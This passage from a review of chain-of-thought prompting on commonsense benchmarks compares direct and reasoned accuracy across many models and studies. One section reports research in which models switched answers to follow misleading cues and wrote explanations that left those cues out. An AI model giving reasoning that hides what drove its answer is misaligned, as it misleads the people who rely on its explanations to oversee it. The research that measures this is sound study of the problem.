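| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Social IQa | 80.7 | 76.2 |
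| Falcon 180B | CommonsenseQA | 91.4 | 78.2 |
| Falcon 180B | Social IQa | 86.6 | 69.4 |

When the researchers repeated the selection method, it gave the same answer 91 to 98 percent of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between the two methods. Reasoning made the methods less consistent in three of the four cases. In the failed eliminations that Balepur and colleagues examined, the models mostly reasoned incorrectly or argued for an option when they should have argued against it.

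The worked examples in this experiment discussed only one option at a time. The results therefore show that these models were poor at arguing against an option, but a chain of thought that compares the two options could do better. The models are also from 2023, and the difference between selection and elimination was already smaller for the larger ones.

#### Several chains for one question

A model that samples its tokens at random can write a different chain each time. Self-consistency uses this variation by collecting several chains for the same question and taking the most common final answer. If some losses come from an occasional bad chain, voting should remove them.

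*Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (Hoshino, Honda and Zhang, 2026) compares direct answers with chain-of-thought answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU. It divides the benchmark into subjects that mainly require calculation or formal reasoning and subjects that mainly require knowledge. On the knowledge subjects, GPT-4o scored 85.6 percent with direct answers and 87.1 percent with one chain of thought. A vote among five chains raised the score to 87.9 percent, and a vote among twenty raised it to 88.0 percent.

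In one example, the question is at which stage of planning a programme a situation analysis takes place. One chain reached the correct answer, that the analysis helps to define the programme. Another placed it in the detailed planning stage. Both explanations sound plausible, and a single chain could have contained either.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose each chain independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, and all the wrong chains choose the same option. A vote among five chains is then right 84 percent of the time. If each chain has a 40 percent chance, the vote is right only 32 percent of the time. Voting would correct an occasional mistake on the toy car question, but not a regular tendency to choose the house.

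The gains on MMLU suggest that random variation between chains lowers GPT-4o's score on knowledge questions by close to one point. Hoshino and colleagues did not apply the same voting to direct answers, so the comparison between five chains and one direct answer partly measures the benefit of voting. MMLU questions test academic knowledge, and we do not know whether the effect is the same size on CommonsenseQA.

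### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

A model that reasons before it answers may already favour an answer and write an argument for it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. The effect varied with the task and model size, and larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on the reasoning.

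In the same year, Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to prompts. Models changed their answers to fit the cues and wrote convincing explanations that didn't mention the cues. Such reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what led to the answer.

#### Answers before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues used a probe to predict the answer a model would give after reasoning from its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-option tasks. Two of the tasks are close to commonsense. In one, the model judges whether a social behaviour is acceptable, and in the other, whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

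AUC measures the probe's performance. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the probe's AUC with the chain-of-thought (CoT) gap, in points, on the same task.

| Model | AUC, social | CoT gap, social | AUC, sport | CoT gap, sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
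| Gemma 2 2B | 0.996 | +2.6 | 0.924 | +9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | −1.2 | 0.956 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.993 | −0.4 | 0.808 | +7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.998 | −1.4 | 0.903 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.998 | −0.6 | 0.961 | +7.4 |

On the social questions, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly, and reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On the sport questions, the answer was harder to predict and reasoning helped more. We would expect this if reasoning mainly matters when the model does not already have an answer. But a high AUC does not prove that the model already has one, because the hidden state may only contain features of the question that let the probe predict the likely answer.

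Removing the reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Cox and colleagues took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sport questions, and one was Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52 percent of its answers.

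When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that pointed to the wrong option, more answers changed. On a task about anachronisms in historical statements, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though reasoning had improved accuracy less there than on the other tasks. A model can therefore have an answer before it writes any reasoning and still follow text that contradicts that answer.

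#### What a probe reads during the reasoning

Probes are harder to interpret once the reasoning has begun. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a hidden state also contains information about the next word. If that word is the final answer, a probe may appear to detect a decision when it has detected only the next word. To separate the two, they used an artificial task with several named candidates and looked at the moment just before the model first mentioned a wrong one.

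In Qwen3.5 4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention 96.6 percent of the time. At the same point, a probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. In Qwen3 8B on MMLU in thinking mode, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Cox and colleagues' probe is less likely to have detected the next candidate instead of the final answer, because it used a hidden state from before the reasoning.

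Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, went further and used hidden states from the reasoning to change direct answers. Their method works like this:

1. Use activation patching to replace the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt with the state from each token of the reasoning in turn.
2. Label each of these states "recovering" if the new answer is correct and "failed" if it is not.
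3. For each question, subtract half the average failed state from the average recovering state, and turn the direct prompt's last hidden state in the resulting direction.

Across 25 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46 percent with direct answers to 85 percent, above the 69 percent it reached with chain of thought. The gain does not show that the model already had the answers, because the labels in step 2 depend on the answer key. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, and the model wrote an average of 232 tokens per question, so some of the states at those tokens may lead to "yes" and others to "no" even if the model has no information about which is right.

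Two other results support this reading. Turning the hidden state towards the average failed state cut accuracy to 9 percent, as expected if the directions carry particular answers. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task did not improve on direct answering. Mehrafarin and Konstas have shown that states from the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model could pick out the helpful states without the answer key.

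#### Following someone else's reasoning

Wan and colleagues tested how the reasoning text itself influences a model's answers on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. They gave a model reasoning written by another model, and kept only the questions where that reasoning supported a different option from the receiving model's direct answer. They also excluded reasoning that did not contain enough information to settle the question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the receiving model followed the reasoning, by the strength of its initial preference.

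| Benchmark | Reasoning written by | Answer given by | Strong preference | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | Olmo 2 7B | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Olmo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Social IQa | Mistral 7B | Olmo 2 7B | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Social IQa | Olmo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

On CommonsenseQA, the models followed contrary reasoning about half the time even when they strongly preferred another answer, and around 80 percent of the time when their preference was weak. The reasoning therefore influences the answer but does not always determine it. A model's own reasoning contradicts its first choice less often, particularly when the model is confident, so it may change fewer answers in an ordinary test.

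#### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with misleading cues on CommonsenseQA. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The other was a block of metadata that appeared to contain the answer. The researchers picked the suggested option at random and looked at cases where a model switched to it. The faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the model acknowledged using the cue, corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

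| Model | Training | Score, metadata cue | Score, professor cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | instructions | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | instructions | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | reasoning | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| QwQ 32B | reasoning | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | distilled reasoning | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | distilled reasoning | 0.41 | 0.33 |
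| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | distilled reasoning | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Models trained only to follow instructions almost never acknowledged the cue. Models trained to reason did so more often, but still failed to mention the professor in more than half of cases. The distilled models, which learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, varied widely in how often they acknowledged the metadata cue. Someone reading any of these chains of thought could easily miss the reason for the answer.

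Unfaithful reasoning can still affect the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. In R1-Distill-Qwen 7B on CommonsenseQA, the probability of the option suggested by the cue rose as the model reasoned, even when the reasoning did not mention the cue. For instruction-trained models on most tasks, the probability of the final answer barely changed, which suggests that the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began.

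Across all the datasets, the distilled models changed their initial answer in 65 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent for the other two groups. This gap may overstate how much they depend on reasoning, because their initial answers may not be a fair test. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B scored 19 percent on CommonsenseQA when it had to answer at once, about what guessing would score, and 86 percent after reasoning. Yet the same model scored 86 percent without reasoning on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, so it probably has the everyday knowledge that CommonsenseQA requires. It more likely scored 19 percent because it failed to give the letter in the required form, and part of the apparent benefit of reasoning would then come from avoiding that failure.

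### Using the list of options while reasoning

A model that reasons after seeing the options can use them as clues. It can rule out implausible options, check each one against the question, or work backwards from one that looks right. To measure how much this helps, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the accuracy of 27 models on 15 benchmarks when they reasoned with the options in view and when they had to answer in their own words. The sources of questions included CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande.

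Some of the difference comes from lucky guesses, since a model that does not know the answer can still pick the right letter. Raman and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k,

where A is accuracy with options, F is accuracy without them and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 85 percent with five options and 50 percent in its own words. Guessing on the questions it cannot answer would raise the 50 percent to 60, so E is 0.25, or 25 points.

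Before this correction, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given answer options. After it, nearly all the models still did better with options. On questions the reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, they picked the option closest to their own answer only about 23 percent of the time.

The researchers also hid the question and showed only the options. On PIQA, where guessing would score 50 percent, all but one of the models trained to reason still scored above 80 percent. One of the two options often describes something that would not work for any purpose, so a model can reject it without knowing the goal. This requires commonsense, but it is not quite the ability the benchmark aims to test.

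Comparing the options is part of the task on CommonsenseQA, so these results do not show that every use of the options is a trick. One question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the options are a doctor, a bookstore, a market, a train station and a mortuary. A model answering in its own words could reasonably say "a library", but that is not an option, and a program that looked for "bookstore" would mark it wrong. Raman and colleagues removed questions that explicitly refer to their options, but questions like this one depend on the options without mentioning them.

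A two-stage test shows more clearly what the options add to the reasoning. The model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must reply with a single letter. After correcting for what the models could get from the options alone, Raman and colleagues found that all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they could see the options while reasoning. They pooled the benchmarks, so the result does not show how large the effect is on CommonsenseQA.

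### What a chain-of-thought score measures

Besides the abilities that a direct score measures, a chain-of-thought score depends on what the model writes and on how it uses that text. Let r be the share of questions where the reasoning supports the right option, f the share of those where the model then gives that option, and d the share of the remaining questions where it gives the right option anyway. Then

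accuracy with chain of thought = r × f + (1 − r) × d.

Suppose one model's reasoning supports the correct option on 80 percent of questions, and the model answers correctly on 95 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. A second model's reasoning supports the correct option on 90 percent of questions, and it answers correctly on 85 percent of those and 35 percent of the rest. Both models score 80 percent overall, but the first more often writes reasoning that supports a wrong option, while the second more often fails to follow reasoning that supports the correct one.

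Wan and colleagues measured these stages separately for Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA. They ordered the questions by how strongly the model's direct answer favoured a wrong option. As this preference grew, overall accuracy fell steadily, but the model's final answer matched its reasoning at a fairly stable rate. Most of the additional errors arose because the reasoning increasingly supported the wrong option. For this model, a chain-of-thought score on difficult questions mainly measures whether it can correct a wrong initial preference by reasoning, which a direct score does not test.

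## How much does reasoning first change accuracy, and on which questions?

On CommonsenseQA, reasoning first changes most models' accuracy by three points or less, and it lowers accuracy more often than it raises it. On school maths problems, the same models gain about 50 points. Much of the research on this subject is about which features of maths problems explain the difference.

### The first comparisons

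The earliest results come from two papers published in 2022. The table gives CommonsenseQA accuracy in percent. The last row comes from Kojima and colleagues, and the other rows from Wei and colleagues. UL2, like LaMDA and PaLM, is a Google model.

| Model | Worked examples | Direct | Chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | yes | 34.2 | 51.4 | +17.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | yes | 53.6 | 57.9 | +4.3 |
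| PaLM 62B | yes | 65.4 | 68.1 | +2.7 |
| PaLM 540B | yes | 78.1 | 79.9 | +1.8 |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3 175B) | yes | 79.5 | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Codex | yes | 82.3 | 77.9 | −4.4 |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3 175B) | no | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

Among the models prompted with worked examples, the gain from reasoning first shrinks as direct accuracy rises, and reasoning lowered accuracy for the two models that did best without it. UL2's large gain started from a direct score only 14 points above guessing, so part of it may come from matching answers to their option labels more easily rather than from better use of commonsense.

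The loss for text-davinci-002 depended on the type of question. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the same model's score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

PaLM 540B gained much more on the other four commonsense tasks that Wei and colleagues tested than on CommonsenseQA. Its score rose from 68.6 to 77.8 percent on StrategyQA, from 49.0 to 65.3 on working out dates, from 80.8 to 91.7 on planning a robot's actions, and from 80.5 to 95.4 on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. All four tasks involve a sequence of steps that a model can write out, which a typical CommonsenseQA question does not. For example, to reject a sentence in which João Moutinho catches a pass in the NFC championship, a model has to recall that Moutinho plays soccer and that the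 NFC championship belongs to American football, then compare the two.

### Fourteen models on CommonsenseQA

Sprague and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 14 models. They used greedy decoding and adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset. They repeated the test with seven worked examples for ten of the models. The table gives their CommonsenseQA scores in percent.

| Model | Direct, no examples | CoT, no examples | Gap | Direct, seven examples | CoT, seven examples | Gap |
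|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.6 | 49.4 | −5.2 | 19.2 | 18.2 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 73.6 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 68.5 | −6.4 | 76.5 | 74.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4 | 83.5 | −0.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1 | 79.2 | −0.9 | 80.8 | 81.8 | +1.0 |
| Phi-3 Small | 80.3 | 81.8 | +1.5 | 80.4 | 80.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 79.0 | 78.5 | −0.5 | 72.9 | 80.3 | +7.4 |
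| Qwen 2 72B | 87.3 | 87.4 | +0.1 | 87.8 | 88.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.9 | 82.5 | −1.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 86.5 | −0.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.0 | 80.6 | +1.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 85.1 | +0.8 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.6 | 79.7 | −2.9 | 83.3 | 81.7 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.9 | 79.9 | −3.0 | – | – | – |
| Average (calculated) | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 | – | – | – |

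Without examples in the prompt, chain of thought scored lower than direct answering for nine models, the same for one and higher for four. The average loss was 1.3 points, but it falls to 0.5 points when two Llama models are excluded. Most of the individual differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average gap (chain-of-thought score minus direct score) from −1.7 to +0.8 points across the ten models tested with and without them. Nearly all of the positive average comes from Qwen 2 7B, and the other nine models average almost exactly zero with examples. Qwen's gap grew mainly because its direct score fell by 6.1 points with examples, while its chain-of-thought score rose by only 1.8.

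Llama 2 7B scored 54.6 percent without examples but fell to the level of guessing in both settings when the prompt included them, probably because the format failed. Excluding this model, examples hardly changed average direct accuracy (80.1 to 80.2 percent) but raised average chain-of-thought accuracy from 78.8 to 81.1 percent, probably because they show the model how to end its reasoning by choosing a single option. Kojima and colleagues' model often failed to do this when given only an instruction to think step by step.

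### The same models on other benchmarks

The next table compares CommonsenseQA with six other datasets, all tested without examples in the prompt. The averages over the 14 models are calculated from the scores that Sprague and colleagues published. MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than the problems in GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Average, direct | Average, CoT | Gap | Models that scored higher with CoT |
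|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2 | 77.9 | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |
| Social IQa | 68.2 | 66.9 | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 86.4 | +0.1 | 8 of 14 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8 | 74.1 | +2.3 | 10 of 14 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7 | 73.0 | +4.3 | 11 of 14 |
| MATH | 21.7 | 49.3 | +27.6 | 14 of 14 |
| GSM8K | 32.1 | 84.4 | +52.2 | 14 of 14 |

The effect varied between models in ways the averages don't show. On PIQA, reasoning first raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 5.2. The Social IQa averages are also probably too low, because three models that scored between 68 and 82 percent on CommonsenseQA scored near chance on Social IQa in both settings. Leaving those three out changes the gap only slightly, to −1.5 points.

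Whether reasoning improves accuracy on commonsense questions depends partly on whether StrategyQA is counted as a commonsense benchmark. Sprague and colleagues include it, and average accuracy in their commonsense category rises from 74.8 to 75.7 percent with chain-of-thought. Without StrategyQA, the average change across the other four benchmarks is −0.1 points. A gain on StrategyQA is less surprising because its questions depend on unstated steps.

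Sprague and colleagues sorted the other datasets into four categories. Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 73.3 to 77.5 percent on knowledge questions, from 58.3 to 60.3 on what they call soft reasoning (everyday reasoning that goes beyond simple inferences), from 45.2 to 56.1 on symbolic tasks, and from 22.6 to 50.2 on mathematical ones. The mathematical category includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the models scored close to chance with or without chain of thought. Without GPQA, the mathematical gain would be about 37 points instead of 28.

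The choice of prompt does not seem to explain the difference between categories. Sprague and colleagues tried four common chain-of-thought instructions with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, and the average results varied little. The multiple-choice format does not fully explain the difference either. On MuSiQue, which asks for short written answers that depend on several linked facts, average accuracy fell from 63.5 to 62.4 percent with reasoning.

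### Results from 110 other papers

Sprague and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had found the same pattern. They started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language technology. They read the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice and found 110 that compared it with direct answers on the same model and dataset. Those 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

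Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across the remaining categories, including commonsense, accuracy averaged 56.1 percent with direct answers and 56.8 percent with chain of thought.

The gain of 0.7 points may overstate the benefit of reasoning. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation as reasoning, for instance by combining the direct answers to several prompts. Publication bias could also inflate the figure, since researchers who propose a new reasoning method have a reason to choose datasets where reasoning helps.

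Some datasets outside maths and logic showed large gains, and several of these contain a hidden symbolic step. In the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, each question describes two situations, and each option gives a judgement on both, such as "wrong, not wrong". A model that has to answer immediately might judge each situation correctly and still choose the wrong combination. If it writes the judgements down first, it then only has to match them to an option.

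### The symbolic explanation

Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps with symbolic problems. They define a problem as symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system, such as arithmetic or logic. If q is the question and f the translation, then

S = f(q), and answer = solve(S),

where S is an expression that a program could solve. "What is 12 × 4?" is symbolic because everyone would translate it in the same way. Their example of a question that isn't symbolic is the CommonsenseQA question about holding a cup upright on a river. Someone could simulate the river, the cup and the water, but there is no agreed way of doing so.

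Many questions lie between these extremes. In the murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset, the murderer is the suspect who has a motive, the means and an opportunity. This rule is formal, but the model needs common sense to decide whether something in the story amounts to a motive. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the mysteries rose from 70.8 to 87.6 percent, while its CommonsenseQA score fell slightly.

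#### Questions with an equals sign

MMLU includes both maths and subjects that involve no calculation, so it can be used to test the explanation within one benchmark. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. As much as 95 percent of the total gain from chain of thought came from the questions with an equals sign.

A small group of questions can produce nearly all of the gain from reasoning. As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of the questions have an equals sign, and reasoning adds 30 points on those and 0.2 points on the rest. The overall gain is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 3.18 points, and 94 percent of it comes from the questions with an equals sign. The actual average MMLU gain over the 14 models was 3.2 points.

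The equals sign is a rough marker and partly a result of the reasoning it is meant to explain. A model writes one when it has found something to calculate, so we can't always use the split to predict which questions will benefit. Small gains are also possible on other questions, such as the 1.5-point gain Hoshino and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the knowledge subjects of MMLU. Still, CommonsenseQA questions rarely give a model anything to calculate, so the absence of a gain there fits the result.

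#### Planning and execution

A model solves a symbolic problem in two stages. It first plans, by translating the question into a formal expression, and then executes, by working out the answer. In one of the study's maths problems, Courtney estimates that a crowd numbered 48 people, and Kelly replies that this overstates the number by 20 percent. The model plans by writing x × 1.2 = 48, then executes by calculating that x is 40.

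To find out which stage benefits from written reasoning, Sprague and colleagues compared five ways of solving such problems:

- The model answers directly.
- The model reasons in ordinary language and then answers.
- The model writes a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then gives the answer at once.
- The model writes the plan and works through it step by step.
- The model writes the plan, and a separate program runs it.

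The comparison used two sets of maths problems and two sets of logic problems. On many of the datasets, models that wrote a plan and then answered immediately got only part of the gain from chain of thought. They generally had to write out the steps to reach the higher scores, and in most cases they did better still when a separate program ran the plan. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results.

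This agrees with the idea that written tokens allow a longer sequence of calculations. It also suggests why CommonsenseQA benefits so little. Once a model has recognised that water falls at a waterfall, it has no further steps to carry out. The planning experiment covered only maths and logic, so applying it to commonsense questions is an inference.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) supports the same general account with separate tests, comparing direct answers with chain of thought on three models and 800 questions from each of four benchmarks. Chain of thought added an average of 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The study also tested the stronger prediction that reasoning would lower scores on tasks that don't need a long sequence of steps, but none of the six results on MMLU and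 ARC-Challenge was negative.

In the same study, chain of thought lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 74.4 to 45.7 percent. This drop does not fit the simple explanation that chain of thought helps on symbolic questions, since programming is symbolic. But a direct answer to a programming question is a whole program, so a model can already work step by step as it writes the code, and extra reasoning has less to add.

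### Is there simply less room to improve?

A model that gets 87 percent of the questions right without reasoning can gain at most 13 points, while one that gets 32 percent right can gain 68. The contrast between CommonsenseQA and GSM8K could therefore come from the difference in starting scores. We can allow for this by calculating the share of errors that reasoning removes:

share of errors removed = CoT gap / (100 − direct accuracy).

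Chain of thought still helps more on math benchmarks than on commonsense ones when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. Based on the average accuracies in Sprague and colleagues' tests, it removes 77 percent of the errors on GSM8K and 35 percent on MATH, but 14 percent on StrategyQA and 8 percent on WinoGrande. On CommonsenseQA, it increases errors by 6 percent.

Weaker models do not gain more from reasoning on CommonsenseQA, although they also have more room to improve there. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had two of the four lowest direct scores without examples, and they lost the most accuracy from reasoning. GPT-4o mini's direct scores on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge were almost equal, at 83.9 and 82.6 percent, but reasoning lowered the first by 1.4 points and raised the second by 10.7.

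Limited room for improvement probably restricts how much the strongest models can gain from reasoning first. GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B both scored 87.3 percent when answering directly, close to the human baseline of 88.9 percent. Some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the answer key, which better reasoning cannot correct.

Symbolic tasks can also gain nothing from reasoning if the model already does them well. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compares Qwen3 models of different sizes with thinking mode on and off. On simple maths, the benefit of thinking was largest for models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters and mostly approached zero for larger ones. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6 27B with one example in the prompt scored 89.9 percent without thinking and 81.9 percent with it.

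### Do commonsense questions have too few steps?

Maths problems may instead benefit because they take several steps, whether or not those steps are symbolic. Wei and colleagues' results let us compare arithmetic problems with different numbers of steps. SingleOp problems need one operation, and MultiArith problems need several. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SingleOp, direct | SingleOp, CoT | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, CoT |
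|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 68B | 36.5 | 40.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 | 76.2 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 | 88.8 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

On one-step arithmetic, reasoning first changes accuracy by −2.3 to +4.3 points, much as it does on CommonsenseQA. The larger models may again have had little room to improve, but LaMDA 68B got nearly two thirds of the one-step problems wrong and still gained only 4.3 points, compared with 23.7 on multi-step problems. The number of steps therefore matters even when a model has plenty of room to improve.

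The number of steps a question requires does not by itself predict how much reasoning first helps. StrategyQA and MuSiQue both require several steps, yet reasoning first changes accuracy by an average of +4.3 points on StrategyQA and −1.2 points on MuSiQue. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the steps in StrategyQA are easy to carry out once the model has found them. For example, writing down a comparison with water does not help a model that misremembers the density of a pear.

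The two explanations are largely compatible. Reasoning seems to help most when a question takes several steps and each step depends on the result of the one before. Long arithmetic and the murder mysteries fit this description, but one-step arithmetic and most of CommonsenseQA do not. In 2022, Wei and colleagues similarly expected the largest gains when the problem is difficult and takes several steps, the model is large, and making models larger has done little to improve direct-answer accuracy.

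*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lengthens CommonsenseQA questions by adding statements that a model has to link together. One original question asks where a person first ends up after leaving the planet, and the answer is outer space. The modified version asks the model to suppose that "pay debts" is part of a forest and that the forest is near the planet. It links each of the other options to something not near the planet, so "pay debts" becomes the right answer.

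The tested models' accuracy fell below chance after a moderate increase in the number of steps. The extra steps clearly make the questions harder, but so do the false statements. A model that ignores these statements and answers from ordinary knowledge will choose outer space and be wrong every time, which would push its score below chance. We therefore can't tell from this result how the number of steps alone affects the benefit of reasoning.

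### Hidden reasoning in simple questions

CommonsenseQA's short questions may require more reasoning than they appear to. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where do all animals live?", with the options the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Some animals live in meadows and zoos, so the model has to account for the word "all" and check each option for exceptions.

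Their framework, ReComSBench, estimates how much reasoning each question needs:

1. Llama 3.1 8B writes several chains of thought for the question.
2. A program keeps the chains that reach the right answer, and a language model lists the separate pieces of knowledge in each.
3. The program selects the chain with the fewest pieces and removes any that are already in the question. The number left is the question's difficulty.

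Lian and colleagues sorted the questions by this number and measured accuracy without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 percent on the easiest third and 59.3 percent on the hardest third, a difference of 24.8 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 87.3 and 67.7 percent, a difference of 19.6 points. After the researchers trained the models on this kind of question, the differences fell to 12.7 and 10.4 points.

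Lian and colleagues also gave the models the missing knowledge in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy rose from 73.2 to 83.8 percent, and the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions shrank to 6.9 points. They take this as evidence that the hard questions require the model to infer something before it can answer.

The difficulty measure weakens this conclusion because it uses the length of the shortest correct chain. If nine of the model's ten chains for a question are correct, the shortest of them is likely to be quite short, but if only one is correct, its length sets the difficulty. Questions the model often gets wrong therefore tend to get higher difficulty scores, even if they need no more reasoning than the others. Gemma's lower accuracy on the same questions does not remove this problem, because different models often get the same questions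 wrong.

The supplied knowledge may also reveal the answer, since it comes from a chain of thought that reached the right option. For the question about animals, one piece of this knowledge is that the earth's surface meets the conditions all animals need, which leaves the model with little reasoning to do.

Even if the hard questions contain hidden reasoning, a chain-of-thought prompt does not seem to supply it reliably. Llama 3.1 8B had the larger difference in accuracy between easy and hard questions, but in Sprague and colleagues' tests, reasoning lowered its accuracy by 6.4 points without examples and 2.5 points with them. Losses on the other questions could outweigh gains on the hard ones. If reasoning added 5 points on the hardest third and subtracted 8 points on each of the other two, the overall gap would be (5 − 8 − 8) / 3, or −3.7 points. Lian and colleagues compared the thirds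 only on accuracy without reasoning, so their results do not show whether this happens. Measuring the CoT gap for each third would test it directly.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

There is much less evidence for newer models. The most direct comparison is in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which tests each Qwen3 model with a standard prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. Qwen3 is a family of open models from 2025 that can answer with thinking mode on or off. The benchmark names in the table below are inferred from the scores, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 1,221 questions for CommonsenseQA, 1,838 for PIQA and 1,267 for WinoGrande.

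| Model | Benchmark | Standard prompt | CoT prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | CommonsenseQA | 83.1 | 82.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | CommonsenseQA | 83.5 | 81.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 83.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | PIQA | 90.3 | 88.5 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | PIQA | 89.9 | 88.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | PIQA | 93.5 | 93.1 | −0.3 |
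| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | WinoGrande | 80.3 | 78.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | WinoGrande | 81.7 | 77.5 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | WinoGrande | 84.7 | 85.5 | +0.8 |

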